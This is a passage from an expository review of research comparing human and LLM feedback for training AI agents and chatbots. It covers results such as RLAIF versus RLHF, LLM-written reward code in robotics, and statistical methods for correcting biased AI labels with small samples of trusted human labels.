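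The prompt also included three summary numbers for the step, which Nazir and Banerjee call objective. They calculated them with principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing many measurements into a few. One of those measurements was the biased score itself, so the LLM was checking the score against numbers partly derived from it.

Agents trained on the corrected scores reached 28.472, the same as with the LLM alone. This would happen whether the LLM had replaced exactly the biased scores or every score it saw. Neither version reports how many scores the LLM flagged or how many flags were right. Nazir and Banerjee define the method only for the aggressive rules, which disagree with the ideal ones so often that an LLM that flagged everything would usually be right. They don't report what happens when the LLM checks unbiased scores, where every flag would be a false alarm.

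They could have measured this without recruiting anyone, because the ideal table gives the correct score for every step. Mixing ideal and aggressive scores in equal numbers would show how often the LLM catches a bad score and how often it makes a good one worse.

### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated raters are common in this field because they cost almost nothing and the experimenter knows the right answer. They usually start from the task's true reward and add a defined error. For example, *RIME* (2024) describes an "oracle" that always prefers the clip with more reward, a rater that calls close pairs equal, and one that reverses its answers with a fixed probability. Researchers can raise that probability gradually to find the error rate at which training fails. Nazir and Banerjee's tables don't allow a similar test because they have no steps between ideal rules and terrible ones.

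The experiment's reward model uses a method borrowed from *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*. That paper also simulated its human feedback and left a study with real users to future work.

Feedback from real people sometimes works about as well as simulated feedback. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early RLHF paper, compared the two on eight simulated robotics tasks. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant. People did better there, apparently because the researchers had asked them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents averaged 78.6 with simulated raters and 75.5 with human ones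 across seven datasets. The gap was much larger on one walking task, where agents scored 108.1 with simulated raters and 90.8 with human ones.

When people give worse feedback, their mistakes differ from the ones in the tables. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human feedback was clearly worse than simulated feedback in three games, Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers attributed this mainly to raters who tried to guide the agent by rewarding promising steps, which taught the reward model the wrong goal. The people who rewarded an empty bowl in the cake-baking experiment were also trying to help and made a similar mistake, which studying a table that rewards reckless driving would not reveal.

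People also can't score thousands of steps one at a time. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that simulated labels come in a more informative form than human ones, and are more numerous and less noisy. These differences can change which training method looks best. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one method did much worse with simulated raters than with human ones, and concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the two as interchangeable.

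### A test with real raters

The highway experiment shows that very bad feedback, added at full strength, can ruin an agent, and that a small general-purpose LLM can score a simple drive without doing so. It does not show whether LLMs are less biased than people, because that would require measuring the biases of both.

The simulator makes it fairly easy to test raters for bias. An experimenter could pause it in a few hundred traffic situations and run each one forward many times to estimate how good each possible action is. Ordinary drivers, driving instructors and several LLMs would then judge the same actions from the same information, without seeing the reward or whether the car later crashed. Suppose the simulator rates two actions as equally good, but one is faster. If a group of raters prefers the faster one 65% of the time, the group is biased towards speed, at least by the simulator's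 standard. The instructors' answers would show whether that standard is sensible.

The experimenter would then train agents on each group's feedback, both directly and through a reward model, with all the scores rescaled to the same size. If reward models amplify bias, a reward model trained on feedback from a group that prefers the faster action 65% of the time should favour that action even more strongly. Other agents would train without feedback. The traffic would have to include slow vehicles that the car must overtake, so that an agent couldn't get a good score by staying in its lane at 20 metres per second.

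## Which source of feedback trains better agents?

Policies trained on LLM feedback have matched policies trained on human feedback at writing summaries, but the results for chatbots are mixed. In robotics, LLMs have done well at writing reward code, because engineers can test the code by training an agent and measuring how well it does the task. Comparing trained agents is more informative than comparing labels, since a biased label does harm only if it changes what the agent learns.

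### Summaries and chatbots

The best-known comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023). It trained a small version of PaLM 2, a Google LLM, to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful or a harmless assistant. For each task, one reward model was fitted to existing human comparisons and another to the choices that a large PaLM 2 made between the same answers. The large model had never been through reinforcement learning, so RLHF could not have given it raters' biases. People then ranked the trained policies' answers or, in the harmlessness task, marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

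| What people judged | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on human feedback | Trained on LLM feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting policy's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared policies trained on LLM feedback with policies trained on human feedback, they chose the LLM-trained policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness, so they had no clear preference. If these evaluators shared biases with the people who had labeled the training data, that should have helped the policies trained on human feedback, which would make the near-even results more impressive for LLM feedback.

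Both kinds of training also made answers longer, which evaluators may have favored. Both trained policies still beat the starting policy after a correction for length. But on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither was meaningfully better than the starting policy after the same correction.

The harmlessness result is limited evidence of a better agent, because a chatbot that refuses every request is also harmless. The 2025 review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* mentions findings that basic RLAIF made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct.

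The LLM's labels were only moderately close to the human ones. With the best prompts, the LLM agreed with the human rater on 78% of summaries, 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 72% of harmlessness comparisons. People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of the summaries, but this comparison makes the LLM look better than it is, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on summaries where the human rater had been confident.

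Using a weaker judge made surprisingly little difference to the trained policy. The small PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 63% of summaries, yet people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting policy 68% of the time, which is not significantly worse than the 71% for the large model. Some of the small model's extra errors were probably noise, which a reward model can partly average out. Label quality still matters, though. Of two policies that differed only in how well their training labels matched people's, the one with the better labels won significantly more often.

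### Removing the reward model

Nazir and Banerjee's highway experiment replaced the rater and removed the reward model at the same time. Lee and colleagues tested the removal separately, with the small PaLM 2 as the judge in both cases. In one version it compared answers, and a reward model learned from its choices. In the other it scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the agent received this reward:

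score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

P(7), for example, is the probability that the LLM gives the answer a 7. If the LLM is 60% likely to give a 7 and 40% likely to give an 8, the score is 7.4. The software then rescales the score to between −1 and 1.

People preferred summaries from the policy trained directly on an LLM's scores to the starting policy's summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model. When people compared the two trained policies, they preferred the directly scored one 60% of the time. One likely reason is that the reward model had learned from the starting policy's summaries and became less reliable as the policy changed, whereas the LLM scored the new summaries themselves. However, the LLM's task also differed, since it scored summaries in one version and compared them in the other.

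This supports the proposal to remove the reward model, at least for summaries and this LLM. It doesn't show that removing it reduces bias, because an LLM that favors confident answers will reward them with or without a reward model.

### Newer comparisons

*RLTHF* (2025) is less favourable to LLM feedback. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train policies on either human or LLM labels. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each policy's answers with those of the starting policy.

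| Source of labels | Win rate on hh-rlhf (chatbot answers) | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | not reported | 56.4% |

On summaries, GPT-4o's labels were almost as good as people's, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but on hh-rlhf, training on GPT-4o's labels led to no improvement. The instructions may be part of the reason, because the human raters in that dataset chose the more helpful answer for some requests and the safer one for others, and an LLM may have weighed these aims differently. Bias in the evaluation is unlikely to explain the advantage of human labels, since the evaluator was also an LLM and one might expect it to favour the policy trained on another LLM's choices.

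The training method can also change which labels look better, so a comparison that uses only one method can mislead. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads an LLM's internal activations, to label pairs from hh-rlhf. Four people then compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on 50,000 original human labels, over 250 pairs of answers in total. The policies trained on human labels won with DPO, but the policy trained on the probe's labels won with IPO, a related method. The researchers say that DPO is the most sensitive to noisy labels, so the probe's poor result with DPO may reflect random errors in its labels more than any bias.

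According to the 2025 review, people often call human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". If that is right, human labels should become more useful relative to LLM labels as a dataset grows, because the noise averages out. Training policies on datasets of several sizes would be a good test of this.

### When an LLM both trains and evaluates

Claude judged the *RLTHF* policies because recruiting people for every comparison is slow and expensive. Lambert points out that LLM-judge software made both preference labels and evaluation cheaper. But if the same LLM provides the labels and evaluates the policies, its biases affect both training and evaluation.

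Suppose two chatbots are equally good, one trained on people's choices and the other on an LLM's. The LLM adds 0.5 points for a confident tone, so the chatbot it trained always sounds confident, while the other never does. If people who don't care about tone compare the two, each wins 50% of the time. If the LLM compares them, its own chatbot wins 62% of the time, so LLM feedback appears to train better chatbots. An evaluator from another company will make the same mistake if it also gives higher scores for a confident tone.

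Some experiments accept this problem to study something else. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one LLM serves as the "gold" evaluator of short stories. Its choices train smaller judges, which then train policies to write stories. All the judges and policies are Qwen3 models. Researchers can use this kind of design to measure cheaply how far a policy drifts from the evaluator's preferences when a weaker judge trains it, but not to find out whether people would enjoy the stories.

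A small human check can show how much an LLM evaluator exaggerates. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy before and after reinforcement learning, using four LLM judges and a group of non-expert people, all blind to which policy wrote each answer.

| Majority verdict of | Trained policy better | Tie | Starting policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
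| People | 50.7% | 40.6% | 8.7% |

The people called many more ties, but when they picked a winner, they chose the trained policy 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the LLM judges. The LLM judges therefore identified the right policy but responded to differences that people didn't see or didn't care about. If two policies were closer in quality, LLM judges could pick a clear winner where people would find none.

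### The same question in training and testing

An evaluation can be circular even when people do the judging. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 7 and also choose between pairs of answers. They fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new requests.

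The picks were evaluated by how often they beat the answers of an older OpenAI model. People made some of these judgements by comparing two answers and others by rating each answer separately. The table shows the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over an answer chosen at random from the 64.

| How people evaluated the answers | Reward model fitted to ratings | Reward model fitted to choices |
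|---|---|---|
| By comparing two answers | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating each answer | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Feedback in the form of choices looked about twice as good as ratings when people evaluated answers by comparing them, but this advantage disappeared when people rated the answers instead. The same pattern appeared when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. Since it also appeared with people, the cause can't simply be that GPT-3.5's evaluations matched its own earlier judgments.

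Asking for a rating seems to draw attention to different qualities than asking for a choice. In one case, the people comparing two answers chose the denser one, while the people rating answers separately marked it down for being dense. Across the dataset, ratings and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs for both people and GPT-3.5. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format. Reversals made up about 14% of pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5.

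A comparison of human and LLM feedback can therefore easily favor one source by accident. If people supply ratings, an LLM supplies choices, and the final evaluation uses choices, the policy trained on the LLM's feedback has an advantage that comes from the format rather than the source. Evaluating both policies in both formats would reveal this advantage.

### A crowd against the task's own reward

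In control tasks, the simulator can measure how well an agent performs, so the comparison doesn't depend on taste. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. One set of agents learned from the votes of 2,033 people, with 50 of them voting on each pair of clips. Another learned from synthetic labels that always favoured the clip with the higher task reward. The experiment used no LLM, but it shows how closely two sets of labels have to match for the agents trained on them to perform alike.

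Each agent learned from ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs, with the last round after 190,000 training steps. In the table, a score of 1 equals that of an agent trained directly on the task's reward.

| Task | Crowd, up to the last round | Synthetic, up to the last round | Crowd, afterwards | Synthetic, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
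| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on the two sources of feedback did almost equally well until the last round, after which the crowd's agents fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues think people struggled to guide the agent once its behaviour was close to the target. People can easily see that a figure lying on its back isn't walking, but find it hard to say which of two decent walks is better.

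How often the crowd and synthetic labels agreed was a poor guide to how similarly the resulting agents performed. In the first round, when both sources labelled the same clips, they agreed on only 58% of pairs for running, but the agents scored 1.01 with crowd labels and 0.96 with synthetic labels. For walking, they agreed on 75% of pairs, but the scores were 0.87 and 0.69. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that agents can perform similarly without close agreement between the labels. Part of the disagreement was probably harmless, because the crowd rated many pairs equal while the synthetic labels included no ties, though forcing a choice between two equally bad clips may teach the agent something false.

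Keeping only the pairs that people agreed on didn't reliably help. Agents trained on the 100 most agreed-on pairs from the first round scored 0.55 at standing and 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random selection. Running improved slightly, from 1.01 to 1.08. The least agreed-on pairs gave the worst results in all three tasks, so agreement is some guide to which pairs are useful, but selecting for it seems to remove useful examples as well.

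This experiment is also circular, because the task's reward both produced the synthetic labels and determined the final score. Some of the gap at standing may exist because the crowd was satisfied with a posture that earned less than the full reward. The score could also miss things that matter to people. One agent that learned to "walk" from the crowd scored around 0.80 even though it was actually running, with both feet off the ground.

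### Writing, training and revising reward code

The reward-writing system Eureka, described by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains an agent on each one and measures how well the agent does the task.
3. It writes a summary of how training went with the best function, including how each term in the reward changed over time.
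4. GPT-4 reads that function and its summary and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the five-round loop five times, so GPT-4 could write up to 400 functions.

The Eureka paper tests Eureka's reward functions on 29 simulated robot tasks, such as walking, opening a cabinet and handing an object from one robot hand to another. It compares them with reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Both were scored on each benchmark's built-in measure of task success. Eureka's functions matched or beat the experts' on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), which the paper's abstract describes as outperforming human experts. The average normalised improvement was 52%.

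On nine of the tasks, the researchers compared the functions with this formula:

normalised score = (Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each name stands for the task score of an agent trained on that reward, and "sparse" is the score of an agent trained only on the task's success measure. If the sparse agent scores 2, the expert's 6 and Eureka's 8, the normalised score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5, which means the gain over the sparse agent is 50% larger with Eureka's reward function than with the expert's.

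The training settings had been tuned to suit the experts' reward functions, which gave the experts an advantage. Eureka benefited from using the task score to choose among hundreds of candidates, because the final evaluation used the same score. GPT-4's early attempts were on average worse than the experts' functions and overtook them only after several rounds. The result therefore shows that an LLM with a good search procedure can beat an expert's finished function, but not that the LLM understands the task better. An expert with the same computing power might also have improved.

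Giving GPT-4 only the task scores, without the training summaries, lowered the average result on the nine tasks by 28.6%. Besides the fact that a robot failed, a summary may show that a penalty for spinning too fast never changed during training, so the agent learned nothing from it.

On the tasks where the researchers tried it, starting Eureka from an expert's reward function worked better than using either the expert's function or Eureka alone. The researchers suggest that people usually know which quantities matter, such as the distance between a hand and an object, but are less good at turning them into a reward. Eureka's functions often correlated only weakly with the experts', and a few correlated negatively but trained much better agents. An engineer who kept only the functions that agreed with the experts' would have discarded those few.

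*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar system that uses advice from people instead of a score. GPT-4 receives a compact description of the robot and its surroundings and writes a reward function. If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and fixes the code. This step reduced the error rate from 10% to almost zero. After training, a person watches a video of the agent and comments in ordinary language, and GPT-4 revises the code.

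On 13 of 17 tasks in which a simulated robot handled objects, agents trained on the first version of this code had success rates and learning speeds about as good as those of agents trained on expert-written code, or better. Simulated robots also learned to do flips, lie down and wave a leg, with success rates of 94% to 100%, but the researchers judged those successes themselves from videos.

Two rounds of comments raised the success rate on a cube-stacking task from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started with an example from another task. Without such an example, its first function was poorer and comments helped less. Comments also helped when an instruction was ambiguous. A four-legged robot told to lie down ended up the wrong way round, and one sentence from the user corrected it. The researchers gave the comments themselves, so ordinary users may be less effective.

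### Why a task score makes LLM errors correctable

Suppose only one in ten of the reward functions an LLM writes is good, and failures are independent. A batch of 16 then contains at least one good function about 81% of the time, and five batches together almost always contain one. The task score identifies the good function, so the LLM can write mostly bad ones without doing any harm.

The score also helps with a systematic error. If every function in the batch lacks a penalty for falling, writing more like them won't help, but the robots will all fall and score poorly, and GPT-4 can then change its approach in the next round. Poems have no such measurement, so someone has to pick the best candidate. If that judge is biased, producing more candidates only gives the judge more chances to choose according to that bias.

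Some labels can be checked in a similar way. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 pairs of paths through a grid correctly by writing code to count visits to the goal. Smaller models had miscounted these visits.

*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rather inaccurate judge can still be useful if results are checked against a measurable outcome. The method uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a sentence such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", instead of having an LLM write code. In a test on images from successful attempts, CLIP recognised 72% of the steps towards completion. Adding its scores to hand-written rewards made simulated robots learn faster and succeed more often. Because the method gives a bonus at every step when the task looks nearly complete, an agent might in principle learn to stop just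 short of the goal, but this would show up in the success rate.

Training on a task score corrects only the errors that the score measures. Ma and colleagues had a person give written advice while Eureka trained a humanoid robot to run. Twenty people then compared this runner with one trained for the best task score. The runner trained with advice was a little slower, so automatic search would have rejected it, but its gait was safer and more stable, and a large majority preferred it.

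### Real people choosing between videos

A person can also take the place of the task score in Eureka's loop. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called In-Context Preference Learning, in which an LLM writes six reward functions per round and the software trains an agent on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. The LLM sees the reward functions for those two agents, along with details of how training went, and writes six more. After five rounds, the person chooses among the five winners. This is equivalent to 49 comparisons, since finding the best and worst of six takes nine per round and the final choice takes four.

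When simulated people always picked by task score, the method needed far fewer comparisons than fitting a reward model from scratch. On a task with a four-legged robot, it scored 12.0, while the best of three older methods scored 8.5 after 15,000 comparisons. A version of Eureka with the same number of candidates scored 10.9, which suggests that knowing only the best and worst functions was about as useful as knowing the scores.

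The researchers then recruited seven volunteers with no experience of these tasks. Five of them worked on tasks with a known score (higher is better):

| Task | No feedback | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Four-legged robot | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow robot hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro robot hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

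Real people's choices led to better scores than no feedback on all five tasks, but the gains on the humanoid and the Allegro hand were tiny, and Yu and colleagues count only three improvements. Each figure is the best of several runs, and results varied widely between runs. The trials with real people used GPT-4o, while the simulated ones used GPT-4, so the table doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the feedback from that of the LLM. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog had to follow random commands, because nobody could tell from a video whether it was obeying.

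People were most useful where no good score existed. The other two volunteers tried to make a humanoid jump like a person. Many early candidates lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would pass a test of height. In one trial, the volunteer instead chose a robot that didn't leave the ground, because its attempt to jump with both legs was closer to the right idea. A score for height would have discarded it. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. All 20 compared the same two videos, so their preference is good evidence about this jump but much weaker evidence about the method.

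### Results by kind of task

LLM-written reward code has the best record when the outcome is measurable, as it is in most of the robot tasks. Much of that success comes from measuring the outcome, which filters out bad code no matter who wrote it. In Metcalf and colleagues' experiment, the crowd's guidance was adequate early on but fell short when the remaining differences were small, which is when a precise score is most useful.

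For broad taste, such as which summary reads better, LLM and human feedback seem about equally good. Lee and colleagues and *RLTHF* both found a difference of only one or two percentage points on Reddit summaries, even though they used different LLMs, training methods and evaluators. People are likely to agree on what makes a good summary of a short post, and LLMs' training data contains many such summaries. For general chatbot requests, the results conflict, so it is hard to say which source is better.

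There is little evidence from training about expert judgement. None of these experiments had specialists compare a policy trained on other specialists' feedback with one trained on an LLM's. Earlier measurements of how often LLM judges agree with doctors or lawyers can't replace such a test, because Metcalf and colleagues found that label agreement predicts an agent's performance poorly. Lee and colleagues advise treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment, where a policy could amplify an LLM's bias.

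When people disagree about values, the choice of final measure can determine which policy wins before the experiment starts. Suppose half the population thinks it is harmful for a chatbot to explain how to grow cannabis, and the other half thinks it is fine. Everyone would rate a refusal harmless, but only 50% would rate an answer harmless, so on this question a policy that always refuses has a much higher harmless rate than one that answers. If the evaluators chose between the two responses instead, the result might be a tie.

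## Can people and LLMs correct each other's feedback?

People and LLMs can correct each other's feedback only if some of the labels are trustworthy by a standard independent of both. With a few hundred such labels, an engineer can remove much of the bias from thousands of cheap LLM labels.

### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but A sounds more confident. If people and an LLM both choose A 65% of the time, their labels don't show that confidence caused the preference. If people instead choose A 57% of the time, the 8-point difference shows that the LLM favors A more than people do, but not which of them is closer to the truth. Asking more LLMs helps little because their errors are correlated.

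Every correction therefore needs some labels that the engineer has an independent reason to trust, though these need not come from people. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* checked LLMs' comparisons of paths through a grid against labels calculated from the task's true reward. Labels can also come from running a piece of code or looking up a date.

Which labels are suitable for correcting an LLM depends on the aim. Labels from a representative sample of users can show what users like, but an engineer who wants accuracy and uses those labels would teach the LLM the users' preference for confident answers.

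### Many LLM labels and a small human sample

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often users would prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. An LLM judges 10,000 pairs of answers and picks A in 64% of them. On a separate random sample of 400 pairs, the LLM picks A 65% of the time and users pick A 57% of the time. The LLM overstates A's popularity by 8 points there, so she subtracts 8 points from the large sample:

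corrected figure = 64% − (65% − 57%) = 56%

Simply pooling all 10,400 labels would give 63.7%, because the LLM's labels swamp the human ones.

The precision of the corrected figure depends on how often the LLM and the users disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the 400 pairs, the LLM favours A in 36 of those disagreements and the users favour A in 4. If they disagree on 30%, the numbers are 76 and 44. The difference is 32 pairs both times, but with more disagreements it would vary more from sample to sample. In symbols,

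standard error = √( p(1 − p)/N + (d − b²)/n )

where p is the LLM's 64%, N is 10,000, d is the rate of disagreement, b is the 8-point bias and n is 400.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels alone | 64% | 0.5 |
| Human labels alone | 57% | 2.5 |
| Corrected, 10% disagreement | 56% | 1.6 |
| Corrected, 30% disagreement | 56% | 2.8 |

The LLM's own figure has the smallest standard error but is the furthest off, which is possible because a standard error measures only chance variation. At 10% disagreement, the correction makes the 400 human labels as informative as about 950. If disagreement is above roughly 24%, the engineer would do better to ignore the LLM. Buying more LLM labels barely helps, since even a million would reduce the error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points.

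A less accurate LLM can still be of some use if the engineer gives its labels less weight:

corrected figure = 57% − w × (65% − 64%)

With w = 1, this is the same calculation as before. At 30% disagreement, a w of about 0.4 gives an estimate of 56.6% with a standard error of 2.3 points, slightly more precise than the human labels alone. Statisticians call this family of methods prediction-powered inference.

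### Correcting the training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to training. Their main method modifies DPO, which adjusts a policy to reduce its "loss", a measure of how badly it fits the labels. They estimate how much the LLM's mistakes distort the loss and subtract the distortion:

corrected loss = average loss on the LLM-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the LLM's label − loss with the person's label)

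The second average covers only the pairs that people labelled. Here w adjusts for human-labelled answers that came from a different chatbot. If both answers in a pair are twice as likely in the LLM-labelled data as in the human-labelled data, the pair counts four times.

The guarantee for this method rests on several assumptions. Some policy within reach of training must fit people's preferences, and those preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The human-labelled data must also cover every kind of answer that matters, because no weight can make up for a sample with no medical questions. Under these conditions, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant multiple of

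√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in the weights)

where v measures how flexible the policy is. The middle term explains the need for people. Quadrupling the human labels halves it, while adding LLM labels leaves it unchanged.

In the main tests, the researchers reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad LLM judge, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small Qwen model served as the LLM judge and a larger one stood in for the human rater. The table shows how often each trained policy's answers beat reference answers or, for film reviews, the starting policy's answers.

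| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Chatbot answers | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Chatbot answers, small Qwen model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

With random reversals, the correction recovered 77% to 92% of the performance lost to the bad labels. Random reversals are noise rather than bias, so the test with the small Qwen model is closer to the real problem, and there the correction recovered about 60%. Some of the "human" labels in the other tests also came from LLMs. More seriously, Xia and colleagues did not train a policy on the trusted labels alone. In the two-chatbot example, an LLM that disagreed with people 40% of the time would have made the simple estimate worse, so the LLM's labels may have added little here too.

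Their second method drops the Bradley-Terry formula and corrects the policy's estimated win rate directly, much as in the two-chatbot example. It recovered less than half of the loss in every test. The proof that it uses the data as efficiently as possible assumes that the LLM's judgements converge on people's, so it doesn't cover a judge with a lasting bias.

### Error rates that differ from answer to answer

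A correction based on the LLM's average error can be accurate overall but wrong for most kinds of question. If half the questions are medical, and the LLM overstates A by 16 points on those and by nothing on the rest, subtracting 8 points from both leaves the medical figure 8 points too high and the other 8 points too low.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate error rates for each answer separately. They consider ratings of single answers, such as thumbs up or down, because users supply these without being asked to compare anything. Let m be the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down and f the chance that a bad answer gets a thumbs-up. Then

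share of thumbs-up = (1 − m − f) × share of good answers + f

Noisy ratings alone generally can't determine m and f. For example, three quite different situations would all produce 60% thumbs-up:

| Share of answers that are good | m | f |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |

A few trusted ratings of similar answers show which situation is the real one. CleanRM has a small network predict m and f for each answer, and repairs every rating with these predictions:

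repaired rating = (rating − f) / (1 − m − f)

where a thumbs-up is 1 and a thumbs-down is 0. If m is 10% and f is 30%, a thumbs-up becomes 1.17 and a thumbs-down becomes −0.5. These values look odd, but they average out correctly. Good answers get a mean of 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and bad ones get 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.

To train the network, the software uses optimal transport, which matches the repaired ratings with the trusted ones so that the matched answers and their ratings differ as little as possible overall. The network therefore learns rates that make the ratings of similar answers agree. If raters often approve of bad answers because they are long, the network can learn a high f for long answers, which corrects this bias as well as noise.

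The researchers tested this on three datasets, keeping 5% of the ratings clean and reversing some of the rest with a probability that varied between answers. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that a reward model explains. On HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings, it was −0.19 without correction, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Correcting with one error rate for all answers raised it to 0.10, and using a separate rate for each answer raised it to 0.34. The improvements on the other datasets were smaller, from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.80. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model also behaved more safely, scoring 0.79 on the safety test HarmBench instead of 0.67.

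Rival methods that used no clean ratings did surprisingly well. The best of them reached 0.29 on HelpSteer, about the same as the best rival that did use clean ratings. Methods without clean ratings have to make assumptions about what errors look like, and those assumptions may have suited these simulated errors. In UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets, the "clean" ratings were an LLM's original ratings, with whatever biases it had.

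### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

A random sample spends much of the human effort on pairs that the LLM has already judged correctly. *RLTHF* describes a way of finding the probable mistakes:

1. An LLM labels every pair, and a reward model learns from the labels.
2. The software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the LLM's label.
3. It reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking, which the reward model strongly contradicts, and people label the pairs just above them.
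4. A new reward model learns from the human labels, each counted several times, and from the best-supported LLM labels. Then the process repeats.

On hh-rlhf, agreement with human choices rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% for the reward model, although people had labelled only 6% of the pairs. Policies trained on the resulting labels beat the starting policy 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs and 55.7% when they labelled every pair. The differences were smaller on Reddit summaries, where the win rates were 62.3%, 59.8% and 60.2% respectively. In a separate test without human labels, five rounds of the process raised accuracy on hh-rlhf only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

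The researchers believe their method beat full human labelling because it removed noisy human labels. They may be right, but relabelling everything with one reward model also removes disagreement between people, and the LLM evaluator may have preferred the more uniform result.

The method is better at finding isolated mistakes than consistent ones. If GPT-4o always favours long answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too and will support the labels that GPT-4o got wrong. Those pairs will then rank near the top, where people rarely check. Worse, if a user asks for a one-sentence reply and GPT-4o correctly picks the short one, the reward model may contradict that label so strongly that the software reverses it. *RLTHF* has people check a sample of well-supported labels as a safeguard, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal that GPT-4o had misunderstood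 the task, but would probably miss a moderate bias.

Two other rules for choosing pairs have a similar weakness, because neither finds mistakes that an LLM makes with confidence. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking people about near-ties, since those are the most ambiguous. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), the LLM can answer that it is not confident, in which case the software drops the pair without asking anyone.

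Sending people only the pairs the LLM is unsure about also makes the simple correction inaccurate. Suppose the LLM is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs and overstates the preference for A by 24 points on those and by 4 points on the rest. Its average bias is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 points. An engineer who sent people only the unsure pairs would subtract 24 points instead of 8 and conclude that 40% of users prefer A.

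The remedy is to choose pairs at random but with unequal probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives a higher probability to pairs on which people are likely to disagree, and a minimum probability to every pair. In the example, the engineer could draw 200 pairs from each group, then count each doubtful pair as 10 pairs and each of the others as 40. This would give the right average, and people would still see some of the LLM's confident verdicts.

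### People who label with an LLM's help

Trusted labels are scarce partly because careful labelling is hard work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can help people do it better. It compared three ways of having people check training data for a reward model. Before any checking, the model's average score on standard tests was 71.0.

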